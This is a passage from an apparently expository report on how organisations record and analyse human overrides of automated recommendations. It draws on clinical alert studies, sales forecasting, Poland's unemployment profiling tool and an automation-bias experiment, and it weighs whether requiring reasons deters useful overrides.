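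The amount of text that changed is a poor guide to how much the change matters. In another of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a law-firm partner corrects a contract that a junior colleague has reviewed with an AI assistant. She raises the cap on liability from 12 months' fees to 24 and adds an exception with no cap. These edits change only a few words, but the client could now recover twice as much. An editor might also rewrite every sentence of a letter without changing anything important. For drafts, then, the "size" of an override should be its effect on money, obligations or people.

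The partner's record has the "intent preserved" flag set to false because she replaced the decision. The flag is less convincing in a software example, where a developer lowers a code-review bot's comment from "warning" to "info" and explains that the warning was a false positive. The example record still marks the intent as preserved. If the warning was false, the bot's judgment was wrong, and an analyst who used the flag to separate badly worded comments from mistaken ones would misclassify this one as badly worded. Organisations that use the flag will need written examples of borderline cases, and should probably have two people label the same set of records to see whether they agree.

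Drafts also go through many versions. CHAP can give a draft one identifier that stays the same through every revision, and give each version its own, so a reader can tell whether last week's approval covers this week's text. But the hash of an earlier version can only confirm that a copy is genuine, so if the organisation has deleted every copy, some of CHAP's sample records would show the text the reviewer added but not the text they removed. Shahid and colleagues describe a founder who faces a dispute over an AI-drafted email about refunds. The provider keeps the draft for only thirty days, and only the founder knows why it seemed acceptable.

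When the recommendation is a plan, the record also has to show which steps the agent had already taken when the operator edited it. Suppose an agent plans to order a new bearing, book a crew and shut pump 14 down on Thursday, and the operator strikes out the shutdown. If the agent had already ordered the bearing, the edit came too late to stop the order, but a reader who saw only the edited plan might think the operator had approved it. CHAP can help because its log is in time order, and an agent's output can cite the outside tools it used, with hashes of their inputs and outputs.

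People can also steer an agent before there is anything to override. A CHAP agent handling a complaint may ask a member of staff whether to refund or replace the item, giving fixed options and a deadline. The agent then writes its draft based on the answer, and the reviewer accepts it unchanged. An override log would not show this exchange, even though a person made the main decision. CHAP logs the question and answer separately, and an analyst should count the answer as a human decision. If the deadline passes and the agent uses its default answer, the record should show that nobody made the decision.

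### What the person has to type

Software can capture most of the fields. A CDS Hooks request identifies the patient and usually the user, and can include the clinical data the service asked for. The action taken is harder to capture if it happens in another system. Singh and colleagues would link a rejected recommendation to the clinician's next action on the same patient, but that action will sometimes be unrelated to the recommendation.

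Only the person who overrides the recommendation can supply the reason, the operational knowledge, the expected result and the intended scope, and entering them takes time. Singh and colleagues consider even 10 seconds of structured entry intolerable in a busy clinic, and would allow one or two clicks. They estimate that a clinician with 200 long-term patients might get 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At 10 seconds each, that is 67 to 100 minutes a week. The water utility can ask for much more than the clinic because it has only 60 overrides a year. If each record took two minutes, the total would be two hours a year across the whole staff.

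As a reasonable minimum, the software would store the case, the time, the inputs, the output as displayed, the model version, the user's response, the final action, the user's role and a key for finding the outcome. The user would choose a reason code and, if the code isn't enough, write one line answering "What do you know that the system doesn't?" A user who chose "no crew available" could leave the line blank.

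A fuller record is justified when a mistake could cause serious harm or would be hard to undo, when the override creates a standing exception, or when a reviewer replaces an agent's decision. It would add the explanation the system displayed, the source of the operational knowledge and a way to check it, the expected result and its date, the approver, the rule that gave them authority, and the override's scope and expiry. Gaube and colleagues also have controllers consider their workload and their confidence in their own judgment, and recording both would help a later reviewer. An organisation with thousands of routine overrides could also request the fuller record for a small random sample of them.

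### Privacy and retention

Free text is the part of a record most likely to contain private information. A doctor might write that a patient can't afford a drug because her husband has lost his job. Boxwala and colleagues note that patients increasingly have access to their own records, and advise respectful wording even in reasons meant for clinicians. Staff deserve the same care. The law-firm partner's record carries the tag "junior-escalation-miss", which records a colleague's mistake in a log designed to be permanent. Engineers who maintain a model usually need to know only the role of the person who overrode it, not their name.

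Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive content in encrypted storage outside the permanent log, with only a reference and a hash in the log. They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved confidentiality, or worked out how a log that nobody can edit fits with the right to erasure in European data-protection law. Deleting the outside copy protects the person concerned, but an auditor can then no longer read the reason for the override.

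How long to keep a record depends on how long the outcome takes to become known. The utility needs its records for at least 30 days after each override, while a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. People also need time to complain or appeal. The utility may want to delete raw sensor data first because it takes up far more space than a line of text, but without that data its engineers can't rerun the old recommendation to find out what went wrong.

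## How reliable are the reasons people give?

Hospitals hold the largest collection of recorded override reasons, most of them from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may display an alert, for instance that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

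Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not from models that have learned from data. A rule might trigger a warning when a patient takes the heart drug digoxin and has a potassium level below 3.0. If a doctor replies that the level is 4.3, anyone can compare that number with the rule and see that it misfired. A single case can't refute a learned model in this way. If a model estimates that a pump has a 38% chance of failing, the estimate may be right even if the pump survives.

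Much else about the hospital alerts also applies to the water utility. In both settings, a busy person who has probably already decided is given a short list of reasons and an empty text box, and faulty data can make a rule's output wrong, as the false zeros did with Allegheny's scores. The main difference is that hospital staff see so many alerts that they may dismiss them by habit. The utility has only 200 recommendations a year, so it could reasonably hope for better answers.

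### Millions of overrides, few reasons

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined every medication alert at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 4.2 million of the 4.4 million alerts, or 95%. The software required them to pick a reason from a list and then offered a box for free text.

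Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43.4% of the overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7%. The second was an option on the list, so doctors could fill in the compulsory field without giving a reason. They typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The option "Physician Approved Override" adds nothing to a log that already shows that a physician made the override. Several other options, such as "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Physician Addressed", also identify who decided but give no information about the patient.

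The totals also show that some of the answers were wrong. Doctors chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 alerts about drug interactions, so at least 19,510 of those answers were given for other kinds of alerts. Many of these were probably warnings about duplicate drugs, which made up four-fifths of all alerts.

An override can be appropriate even if the recorded reason for it is poor. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate, but only 43% of those for alerts about new drug allergies. (The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, so 79% is not an estimate for all 4.2 million.) Somebody trying to make the allergy alerts safer would want to know what distinguished the appropriate overrides from the others, which can't be learned from "Physician Approved Override".

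### Reasons that are really promises

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant alerts. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, often because the two drugs together could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate overrides might have been lower in a sample of ordinary prescribers.

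The most common reason, given for 44% of the overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues searched patients' charts to see whether the prescriber had ordered the relevant test in time (within three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin). They found the monitoring in only 43 (36%) of the 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, although prescribers could have ordered tests when the alert appeared. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

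"Patient has already tolerated combination" appeared more reliable. In 63 of 78 cases, the patient had been taking the newer drug long enough for the claim to be plausible. This reason describes something that has already happened, while a doctor who writes "will monitor" may sincerely intend to order a blood test and then forget. An analyst should therefore treat "will monitor" as a task to follow up, not as evidence that anyone monitored the patient.

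The form asked prescribers who picked "Other" to explain why, but they did so in only 18 of 98 cases (3.6% of all overrides). For 70 of the 80 blank answers, the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes, so a blank doesn't mean the prescriber had no reason. Free text was even rarer in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where doctors at one hospital used it for 0.6% of 6,551 overrides and gave no reason for 13%.

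*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, is harder to interpret. It examined an alert recommending treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. In a trial at 15 primary-care clinics, the alert appeared 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

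Samal and colleagues regard these as sensible reasons to delay. They may be right, but the alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart and blocked the screen until the doctor responded, so some doctors may have clicked "Will review chart" just to get to the chart. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Doctors also chose "remind me next visit", which required no reason, 182 times. Samal and colleagues suspect that they sometimes did so to avoid the form.

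Some doctors probably intended to do what they said. Doctors who saw the alert ordered treatment in line with its advice more often than those who didn't (50% against 35%), counting orders placed outside the alert. But that comparison doesn't show whether doctors who said they would repeat a measurement did so.

Stated reasons can also affect how researchers judge overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.79 to 0.97. But each study set its own criteria, and the settings ranged from intensive care to outpatient clinics.

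According to Poly and colleagues, reviewers counted an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and fitted the guidelines. An override can therefore count as appropriate even if the doctor promised an action and never took it. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of their 496 overrides appropriate, but found that prescribers had carried out the action they intended in only 214. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber takes that action, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68% to 43%.

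### How the form shapes the answer

People can choose only from the reasons a form lists, and the most common reason varies greatly between forms.

| Study | Options on the form | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alsaidan and colleagues | Mostly who reviewed or approved the order | "Physician Approved Override" (43%) |
| Slight and colleagues | Will monitor, will adjust dose, already tolerated, no alternatives, other | "Will monitor as recommended" (44%) |
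| Samal and colleagues | Will repeat measurement, order a different dose, discuss with patient, review chart, other | "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (38%) |

The alerts and patients also differed, so the lists of reasons don't explain everything. But doctors in Riyadh couldn't have picked "will monitor", because it wasn't on their list.

For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected the lists of override reasons that ten American health-care organisations used in 2016. The lists ranged from 3 to 100 options. At seven of the ten sites, the list for drug-interaction alerts included options that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT Pregnant", typically because the site used one list for every kind of alert. Staff chose these irrelevant options 84,911 times,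 in about 4% of the overrides with a reason. This count doesn't include cases where a doctor picked the wrong option from several plausible ones, because those errors can't be identified from the log.

Wright and colleagues suspect that many people click the top reason on the list, or a random one, to get on with the order. They couldn't test this because they had no data on how the lists looked on screen. An organisation could easily test it by reversing the list for half its staff. If 50% of operators choose "sensor recently refitted" when it is at the top and 30% do when it is at the bottom, some are choosing it because of its position.

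People in a hurry choose catch-all options such as "Other", and so do people whose real reason is missing from the list. Removing "Other" would push both groups into giving false answers, so it is better to keep it and track how often people use it. A sudden rise may mean that something has happened that the list doesn't cover.

Requiring a reason guarantees an entry, but the entry may be worthless. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters. Where reasons were optional, staff at different sites gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that requiring a justification for the most serious alerts has proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

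The buttons in an alert affect the override records, as does the list of reasons. At some of Wright and colleagues' sites, doctors could not stop a patient's existing drug from within the alert, so a doctor who agreed with the warning and wanted to stop that drug had to override the alert first. Staff gave reasons of this kind, such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug", for nearly 12,000 overrides, which would look like disagreements if no reason had been recorded.

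Even a well-designed form usually asks for a reason after the person has decided. By the time the alert appears, the doctor has chosen the drug and may have discussed it with the patient. The reason they enter may be the one that persuaded them or the one that is easiest to defend. Wright and colleagues note that override reasons may serve as evidence in a malpractice case, as messages to pharmacists, and as data for the people who maintain the alerts. A doctor thinking about malpractice will prefer "benefit outweighs risk" to "I didn't read the alert". None of the ten sites listed the second reason as an option, though it may often be true.

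### Angry comments that exposed broken alerts

Free text has a poor record so far, but hospitals have also used it to find faults that nobody had noticed. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed that some comments were unusually angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) followed this up in *Cranky comments*. Of the 282 rules that had displayed at least one alert between May 2015 and March 2017, they studied the 120 that had received ten or more comments.

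A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher then checked the findings. They called a rule "broken" if it had displayed an alert at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that ignored an important fact in the patient's chart. In total, the review of comments found problems in 75 rules, or 27% of all those in use. The true number may be higher, because nobody investigated the rules with few comments.

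One of the broken rules was the digoxin warning. A doctor had written "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The alert also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word in the potassium field, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one. One doctor wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The rule missed carvedilol because it checked only for beta blockers, and the drug database classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker". A third rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine. An exasperated doctor pointed out that the tests are unnecessary if the patient is using cyclosporine eye drops.

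A list of reason codes probably wouldn't have caught these faults. Designers can list only the problems they have thought of, and if they had thought of eye drops, they would have fixed the rule. "Inaccurate warning" would have been true in all three cases, but it wouldn't have shown the maintenance team where to look.

Aaron and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which rules to investigate first. Ranking the rules by how often people commented on them put 8 faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random order. Ranking them by the proportion of comments with words or punctuation that suggested frustration put 16 there. A statistical classifier trained on labelled comments put 17 there, but it took much more work to set up. The researchers developed their list of frustration words using the same hospital's comments, so it may work less well elsewhere.

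In the end, the hospital decided to read every comment. The maintenance team now gets a daily email of the previous 24 hours' comments, with the angry ones highlighted. The reading is manageable because the 120 rules received only about 55 comments a day (36,369 in about 22 months), with an average length of 25 characters.

### Using a language model to read the comments

Some hospitals get more comments than anyone has time to read. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could summarise them. They selected eight alerts with 3,919 comments in total. GPT-4 summarised the comments on each alert, and so did two doctors working independently. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

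| | GPT-4 | Doctors | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.176 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.499 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.011 |

The clearest difference was in completeness. On an alert about preventing blood clots, many doctors wrote that the patient was "ambulatory", meaning up and walking. GPT-4 included this reason, but one of the human summaries missed it and the other took "ambulatory" to mean an outpatient clinic. Liu and colleagues also describe GPT-4's summaries as significantly more useful, but the P-value of 0.011 is just above their own threshold of 0.01, and the scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

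Even GPT-4 scored only a little above neutral for completeness, which matters if the aim is to find faults. A summary lists the common reasons, but only one comment may identify a broken rule. Summaries can also be too vague to act on. GPT-4 produced the category "specific medical circumstances", while one of the doctors noted that the alert was checking the time of a blood test incorrectly. GPT-4 originally included example comments under each reason, which Liu and colleagues removed to keep the comparison blind. A maintenance team should keep these examples and link them to the full records.

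Liu and colleagues estimated that a newer version of GPT-4 could process a year's comments on 195 alerts for $8.17. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect free text because their earlier work had found that it often contained patients' health information and sometimes passwords. Vanderbilt ran GPT-4 in a protected environment and filtered out comments that seemed to contain passwords.

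Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led anyone to improve an alert. In their newer study, Samal and colleagues sorted the 98 comments by hand, according to whether the alert had given the right information to the right person at the right time. Some comments contained precise medical facts, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had had dangerous swelling in reaction to the recommended type of drug. Another comment was just "x". The 2026 review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises hospitals to monitor the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards, as well as the override rate.

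### Getting better reasons

One remedy is a short list of reasons tailored to the particular drug interaction, as Wright and colleagues recommend. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that 20 prescribers in a simulated test gave more clinically appropriate reasons when they picked from a predefined list than when they typed their own. *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts* (Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) also reported an improvement with customised reasons.

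These results are encouraging, but an appropriate reason is not necessarily a true one. If every option on the list is sensible, even someone who clicks at random will give a sensible answer. A short list also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. At two of Wright and colleagues' ten sites, the list had only three reasons and choosing one was optional. Staff gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one site and 82% at the other.

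A good list of reasons would have one option for each action the organisation could take in response. At the water utility, "sensor reading looks wrong" would go to a technician, "no crew available" to whoever sets the staffing budget, and "I think the risk is lower than this" to the team that maintains the model. Options that lead to the same action can be merged, and any that lead to no action can be removed.

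Reasons like these can be useful even if some are wrong. In the earlier pump example, operators chose "sensor recently refitted" 30 times, with 1 failure, and "no crew available" 18 times, with 7 failures. Suppose another six operators had no crew but clicked the refitted-sensor option because it came first, and two of their pumps failed. The log would show 36 overrides for refitted sensors, with 3 failures (8%). An engineer would still see that those pumps failed far less often than the predicted 30%. But the log would show only 18 crew shortages instead of 24, making the case for hiring more staff look weaker than it was.

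The utility could catch this particular error by comparing the overrides with its maintenance log, which shows which sensors a crew had refitted. This is a good reason to offer options that state a checkable fact, such as "sensor recently refitted", rather than options like "operator judgment" that can't be proved wrong.

Free text should be optional. Most people will leave the box empty, but the Boston comments show that a few good entries can achieve a lot, and these would be harder to find among entries like "Gjgfh" if the box were compulsory. Somebody has to read the comments and preferably reply. Liu and colleagues expect staff to write more useful comments if they see that these lead to changes, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

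When no other record can confirm the reasons people give, the organisation can ask them directly. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* combined an analysis of overrides with a survey of the hospital staff who used the system. Both methods found the same faults. For example, the software warned about two blood thinners if a doctor had prescribed them within 14 days of each other, even if the patient never took both at once. The remedy was to set different time windows for different interactions.

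A survey of people's habits can't show whether a particular record is accurate. To check that, the utility could interview the operators behind a random sample of overrides within a day or two of each one, while they still remember it. The interviewer should ask what happened before mentioning the recorded reason, or many operators will simply confirm it. The interviewer should also come from outside the operator's chain of command, since few people will tell their manager that they clicked the first option to clear the screen.

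The sample needn't be large. If 70 out of 100 interviews matched the recorded reason, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 60% and 78%. With 60 overrides a year, the utility could interview every operator who made one. The Riyadh hospitals, with about 4,500 overrides a day, could have done 100 interviews in ten days by picking ten overrides at random each day. People forget things and tidy up their accounts, so interviews have errors too, but they can reveal reasons that the form has no option for, such as "I never looked at the sensor."

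## Does having to explain an override discourage people from making one?

Most of the forms described so far, including the Riyadh alerts and Allegheny County's "mandatory" referrals, require a reason only from people who reject or change a recommendation, while accepting one usually takes a single click.

Some doctors in the kidney-disease trial may have postponed the alert just to avoid giving a reason. An organisation that asks for reasons may therefore get fewer overrides. Preventing careless overrides would be welcome, but the requirement could also discourage correct ones, which would be harmful.

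### Which overrides disappear

A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose the system recommends taking a pump out of service and the operator thinks the pump is fine. Rejecting the recommendation saves an amount G if the operator is right and costs an amount L if the pump then fails. If q is the operator's own estimate of the chance of being right, rejecting is worthwhile when

*q > L / (G + L)*

Say that a needless removal wastes 10 hours of work, and that a failure costs 30 hours more than a planned removal. The operator should then reject the recommendation if they are more than 75% sure (30/40). Now the utility adds a long form and a possible interview with a manager, which the operator dislikes as much as two hours of work. Calling this personal cost c, the condition becomes

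*q > (L + c) / (G + L)*

The operator now has to be more than 80% sure (32/40) to override, so the form has removed the overrides that operators felt between 75% and 80% sure about. If operators who feel 78% sure are right 78% of the time, the utility has lost good overrides, but if they are right only half the time, it is better off without them. The effect of the form therefore depends on whether operators are overconfident or underconfident.

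The form is also harder for some people to fill in than for others, even though they are no more likely to be wrong. An operator who has listened to the same pump for twenty years may hear that it is running normally but be unable to explain how they can tell. Somebody covering two stations on a night shift has less time to write than a colleague on a quiet afternoon.

### Evidence that a reason can improve decisions

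The best evidence for asking people to explain their overrides comes from sales forecasting. Companies often produce a forecast with statistical software and let staff adjust it, for example to account for a promotion next month that isn't in the software's data. These adjustments can help, but staff also make changes they shouldn't. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found that staff at four companies adjusted forecasts excessively, and they asked readers whether their own forecasts would be any less accurate if they made half as many changes.

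Goodwin (2000) tested three ways to get people to make better use of a statistical forecast. The first made the forecast the default, so people had to explicitly request a change. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third asked for an adjustment, such as "add 20", instead of a new forecast. The first two improved both people's use of the forecast and accuracy, while the third was less successful.

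This supports requiring reasons, because accuracy improved even though some of the forecasts needed changing. The requirement may have deterred some useful adjustments, but it must have prevented enough bad ones to make up for them. But the explicit request also worked, without requiring an explanation. If an organisation only wants to stop careless changes, asking "Are you sure you want to change this?" may prevent some of them. Forecasters in an experiment also have little to fear from writing down a bad reason, unlike an employee whose manager will read it.

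Fairness is another reason to ask people to explain their overrides. Riley (2024) cites evidence that judges' overrides of pretrial risk scores more often favour white defendants. Courts use these scores when deciding whom to release before trial. A court could find this pattern by counting overrides, but it would need the judges' reasons to learn whether they excuse a missed court date for one defendant and hold it against another.

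In a small study of children's services, Snow (2020) found that more than a third of practitioners ignored their algorithmic tool and that deferring to it was very uncommon. A manager there would have good reason to ask staff why they override the tool, but people who never look at a recommendation may have little to write about it.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles with a scoring tool that used fixed rules rather than a learned model. Eight of its 24 questions drew on data the job centre already held, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of unemployed people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes and in practice often left them with no help at all. They could not appeal, so they depended on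 the counsellor to correct a mistake.

Counsellors could change the computed profile, but they had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Many counsellors knew they could make changes, since 49.3% had done so at least once.

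Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the written justification, which took time and could be inspected by the ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's decision to scrap the tool, similarly reports that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

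Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. A justification that took two minutes to write would have made the interview almost 40% longer. The counsellor would have done the extra work, while the benefit, perhaps a place on a training course, went to the unemployed person.

Agreement with the tool is unlikely to explain the low override rate by itself. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Still, some counsellors did not want to override it. One told the researchers that the third profile was "a big plus" because she no longer had to look after the people in it and had more time for those she could help.

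The low override rate also leaves out a good deal of disagreement. Counsellors entered most of the answers themselves and did not have to justify them. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the problem, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. She was trying to describe a person on a form that lacked the right option, but others chose answers to get the profile they wanted. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the tool without openly correcting it.

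Choosing an answer to change the result is an input override, but the log records it as an acceptance. The justification requirement may therefore have hidden disagreement without ending it. It may also have damaged the data, because an analyst who counted the answers would conclude that homeless people in that office faced unusually strong competition for jobs.

We can't tell from the Polish figures how much of the reluctance came from having to write a justification. The justification requirement, the warning and the ministry's monitoring all arrived with the tool, so there were no job centres without them for comparison. Local management also mattered. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. *How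 Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on whether staff oversee a system. Dropping the justification might have changed little at a job centre that kept the same workload and anxious supervisors.

### Following a failing system

People may override too rarely even when nobody asks them to explain why. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

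Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then secretly lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

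In the first block, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly. They would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides lowered their accuracy overall. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, so participants could be correct only by overriding it. They did so in 58% of cases and accepted the wrong recommendation in the other 42%.

Not all of those acceptances were deference, since some participants would have misheard the recording without any help. But in the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer, unassisted accuracy didn't decline significantly across the blocks, and from the second block onwards people did worse with the AI's help than without it. Some of them must therefore have given the correct answer, seen the AI's wrong one and switched. In the last block that group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer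 first, so answering first didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes either.

An override log would record this kind of switch as an ordinary acceptance. A high acceptance rate, such as Poland's 99.4%, is therefore weak evidence that staff think a system is right.

Few participants knew that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in its reliability unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants who answered first also became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

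In terms of the pump calculation, their q had become too low. A form would have made overriding harder for people who already had too little confidence, just when the system most needed correcting. Goodwin's forecasters had the opposite problem, because they habitually changed forecasts that were already reliable. This may be why requiring reasons could help in one setting and harm in the other.

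The experiment didn't measure deterrence, because nobody had to justify an override. Participants also had no patient to examine, nearly half had no professional experience, and a real system would rarely go from 90% accuracy to none within 40 cases. A doctor seeing a patient might catch errors these participants missed, or might be too busy to listen twice.

### Blame and monitoring

Even a short override form gives an employee who is worried about blame good reason to accept the system's recommendation, because the form records what the system advised, who rejected the advice and when. Suppose the system recommends removing a pump from service. If the operator leaves the pump running and it fails, the record shows that they were warned. If they remove a healthy pump, there is no failure to investigate. Even when accepting a recommendation leads to visible harm, the operator can say that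 they followed the system.

Doctors also worry about malpractice suits, though a recorded reason could help a doctor's defence. If she writes that the patient's potassium was 5.6, the note shows that she read the advice and had a medical objection to it, whereas writing only "disagree" looks careless. But she may decide that accepting the advice is safer than writing any note. A hospital can weaken that incentive by making clear that accepting is also a decision, and that "the computer recommended it" won't excuse a doctor who ignored a fact in the chart.

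Counting overrides by person creates a similar problem. Banks have regulatory reasons to analyse overrides by named person. But if operators learn that a manager dislikes high counts, the easiest way to lower theirs is to accept more recommendations, including bad ones. Managers who look at individual figures should give the same attention to people who never override, because someone who accepts 200 recommendations out of 200 may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading the recommendations.

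Green (2022) objects more broadly that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm their algorithms do. The criticism fits Poland quite well. The ministry could say that counsellors had the final say, though it had given them about five minutes per person and warned them about using that power. Green wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. The Polish ministry would then have had to justify its system before requiring counsellors to explain their overrides.

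Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to share responsibility, because they can monitor a system across many patients, while a doctor sees one at a time. This would relieve some of the pressure on individual staff, but it wouldn't remove the need for overrides, because statistical monitoring may take weeks to detect a fault and patients need a correct diagnosis before then.

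### Reducing the deterrent

The simplest remedy is to make the explanation cheap, with a single reason code for routine overrides and no warning that somebody is watching.

Another proposal is to ask for brief reasons for a random sample of acceptances. This would show why people accept, which a normal log doesn't record. But a small sample does little to make accepting as much work as overriding. If the Polish tool had asked counsellors to explain one acceptance in every hundred, it would have collected about ten explanations per 1,000 interviews, more than the six or so from changed profiles. But a counsellor would still have had only a 1% chance of having to explain an acceptance, compared with a certainty of having to explain a change.

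To make overriding a recommendation no more work than accepting one, the software would have to ask for reasons at the same rate in both cases, and only after the decision was final. A clinician who gets 400 to 600 recommendations a week could be asked about a random 2% of them, or 8 to 12 a week. At ten seconds each, that would take two minutes at most. The drawback is that the hospital would lose the reasons for most overrides, including the rare one that would have revealed a broken rule. The hospital should therefore keep an optional comment box on every recommendation.

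The water utility can ask for a reason on all 200 recommendations rather than a sample, since at a minute each this would take three hours and twenty minutes a year. Operators who accept a recommendation would mostly answer "Why did you accept?" with "I agree", so the form should ask them what they checked, with options such as "maintenance log", "handheld reading" and "nothing beyond the screen". Operators who checked nothing beyond the screen will say so only if it is safe to do so.

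This is the argument for separating records kept for learning from records used for discipline. Aviation has long done something similar. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before passing the reports on. An organisation can't copy this completely, because auditors and the people affected by a decision may need to know who made it, but it could keep two records. The official one would contain the decision, the person responsible, their authority and a short reason. A separate, unnamed note would go only to the team that maintains the system, and could include comments such as "I wasn't sure, but the form takes too long, so I accepted".

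Such a promise has limits, and the organisation should explain them to staff in advance. If only one operator works nights, removing the name from a night-shift note doesn't conceal who wrote it. A court may order the organisation to hand over its notes. Managers also need to be free to investigate discrimination or deliberate sabotage, so the rule should state which kinds of conduct lose protection and who decides. Staff will stop believing a vague assurance that records are "for learning" the first time a manager uses a record in a disciplinary meeting.

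The last remedy is to tell people what their overrides changed. The operator who reported a refitted sensor should hear that the handheld meter read 2.7 mm/s and that the crew now fits sensors differently. That makes the next explanation feel less like a waste of time. Feedback should also cover bad overrides and mistaken acceptances, because its other purpose is to help people match their confidence to their accuracy. Participants in the heart-sound study might have trusted their own judgment more if they had known that their unassisted answers were still as accurate as before.

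None of these remedies is supported by experimental evidence like Goodwin's on asking forecasters for reasons. An organisation with many sites could gather some by introducing the justification requirement at a randomly chosen half of them. If overrides fall there, it should check how many of the cases in which staff now accept the recommendation went wrong. It should also compare the data that staff enter at the two groups of sites, in case staff are avoiding overrides by changing their answers to the system's questions to get the recommendation they want.

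## How can anyone tell whether an override was right?

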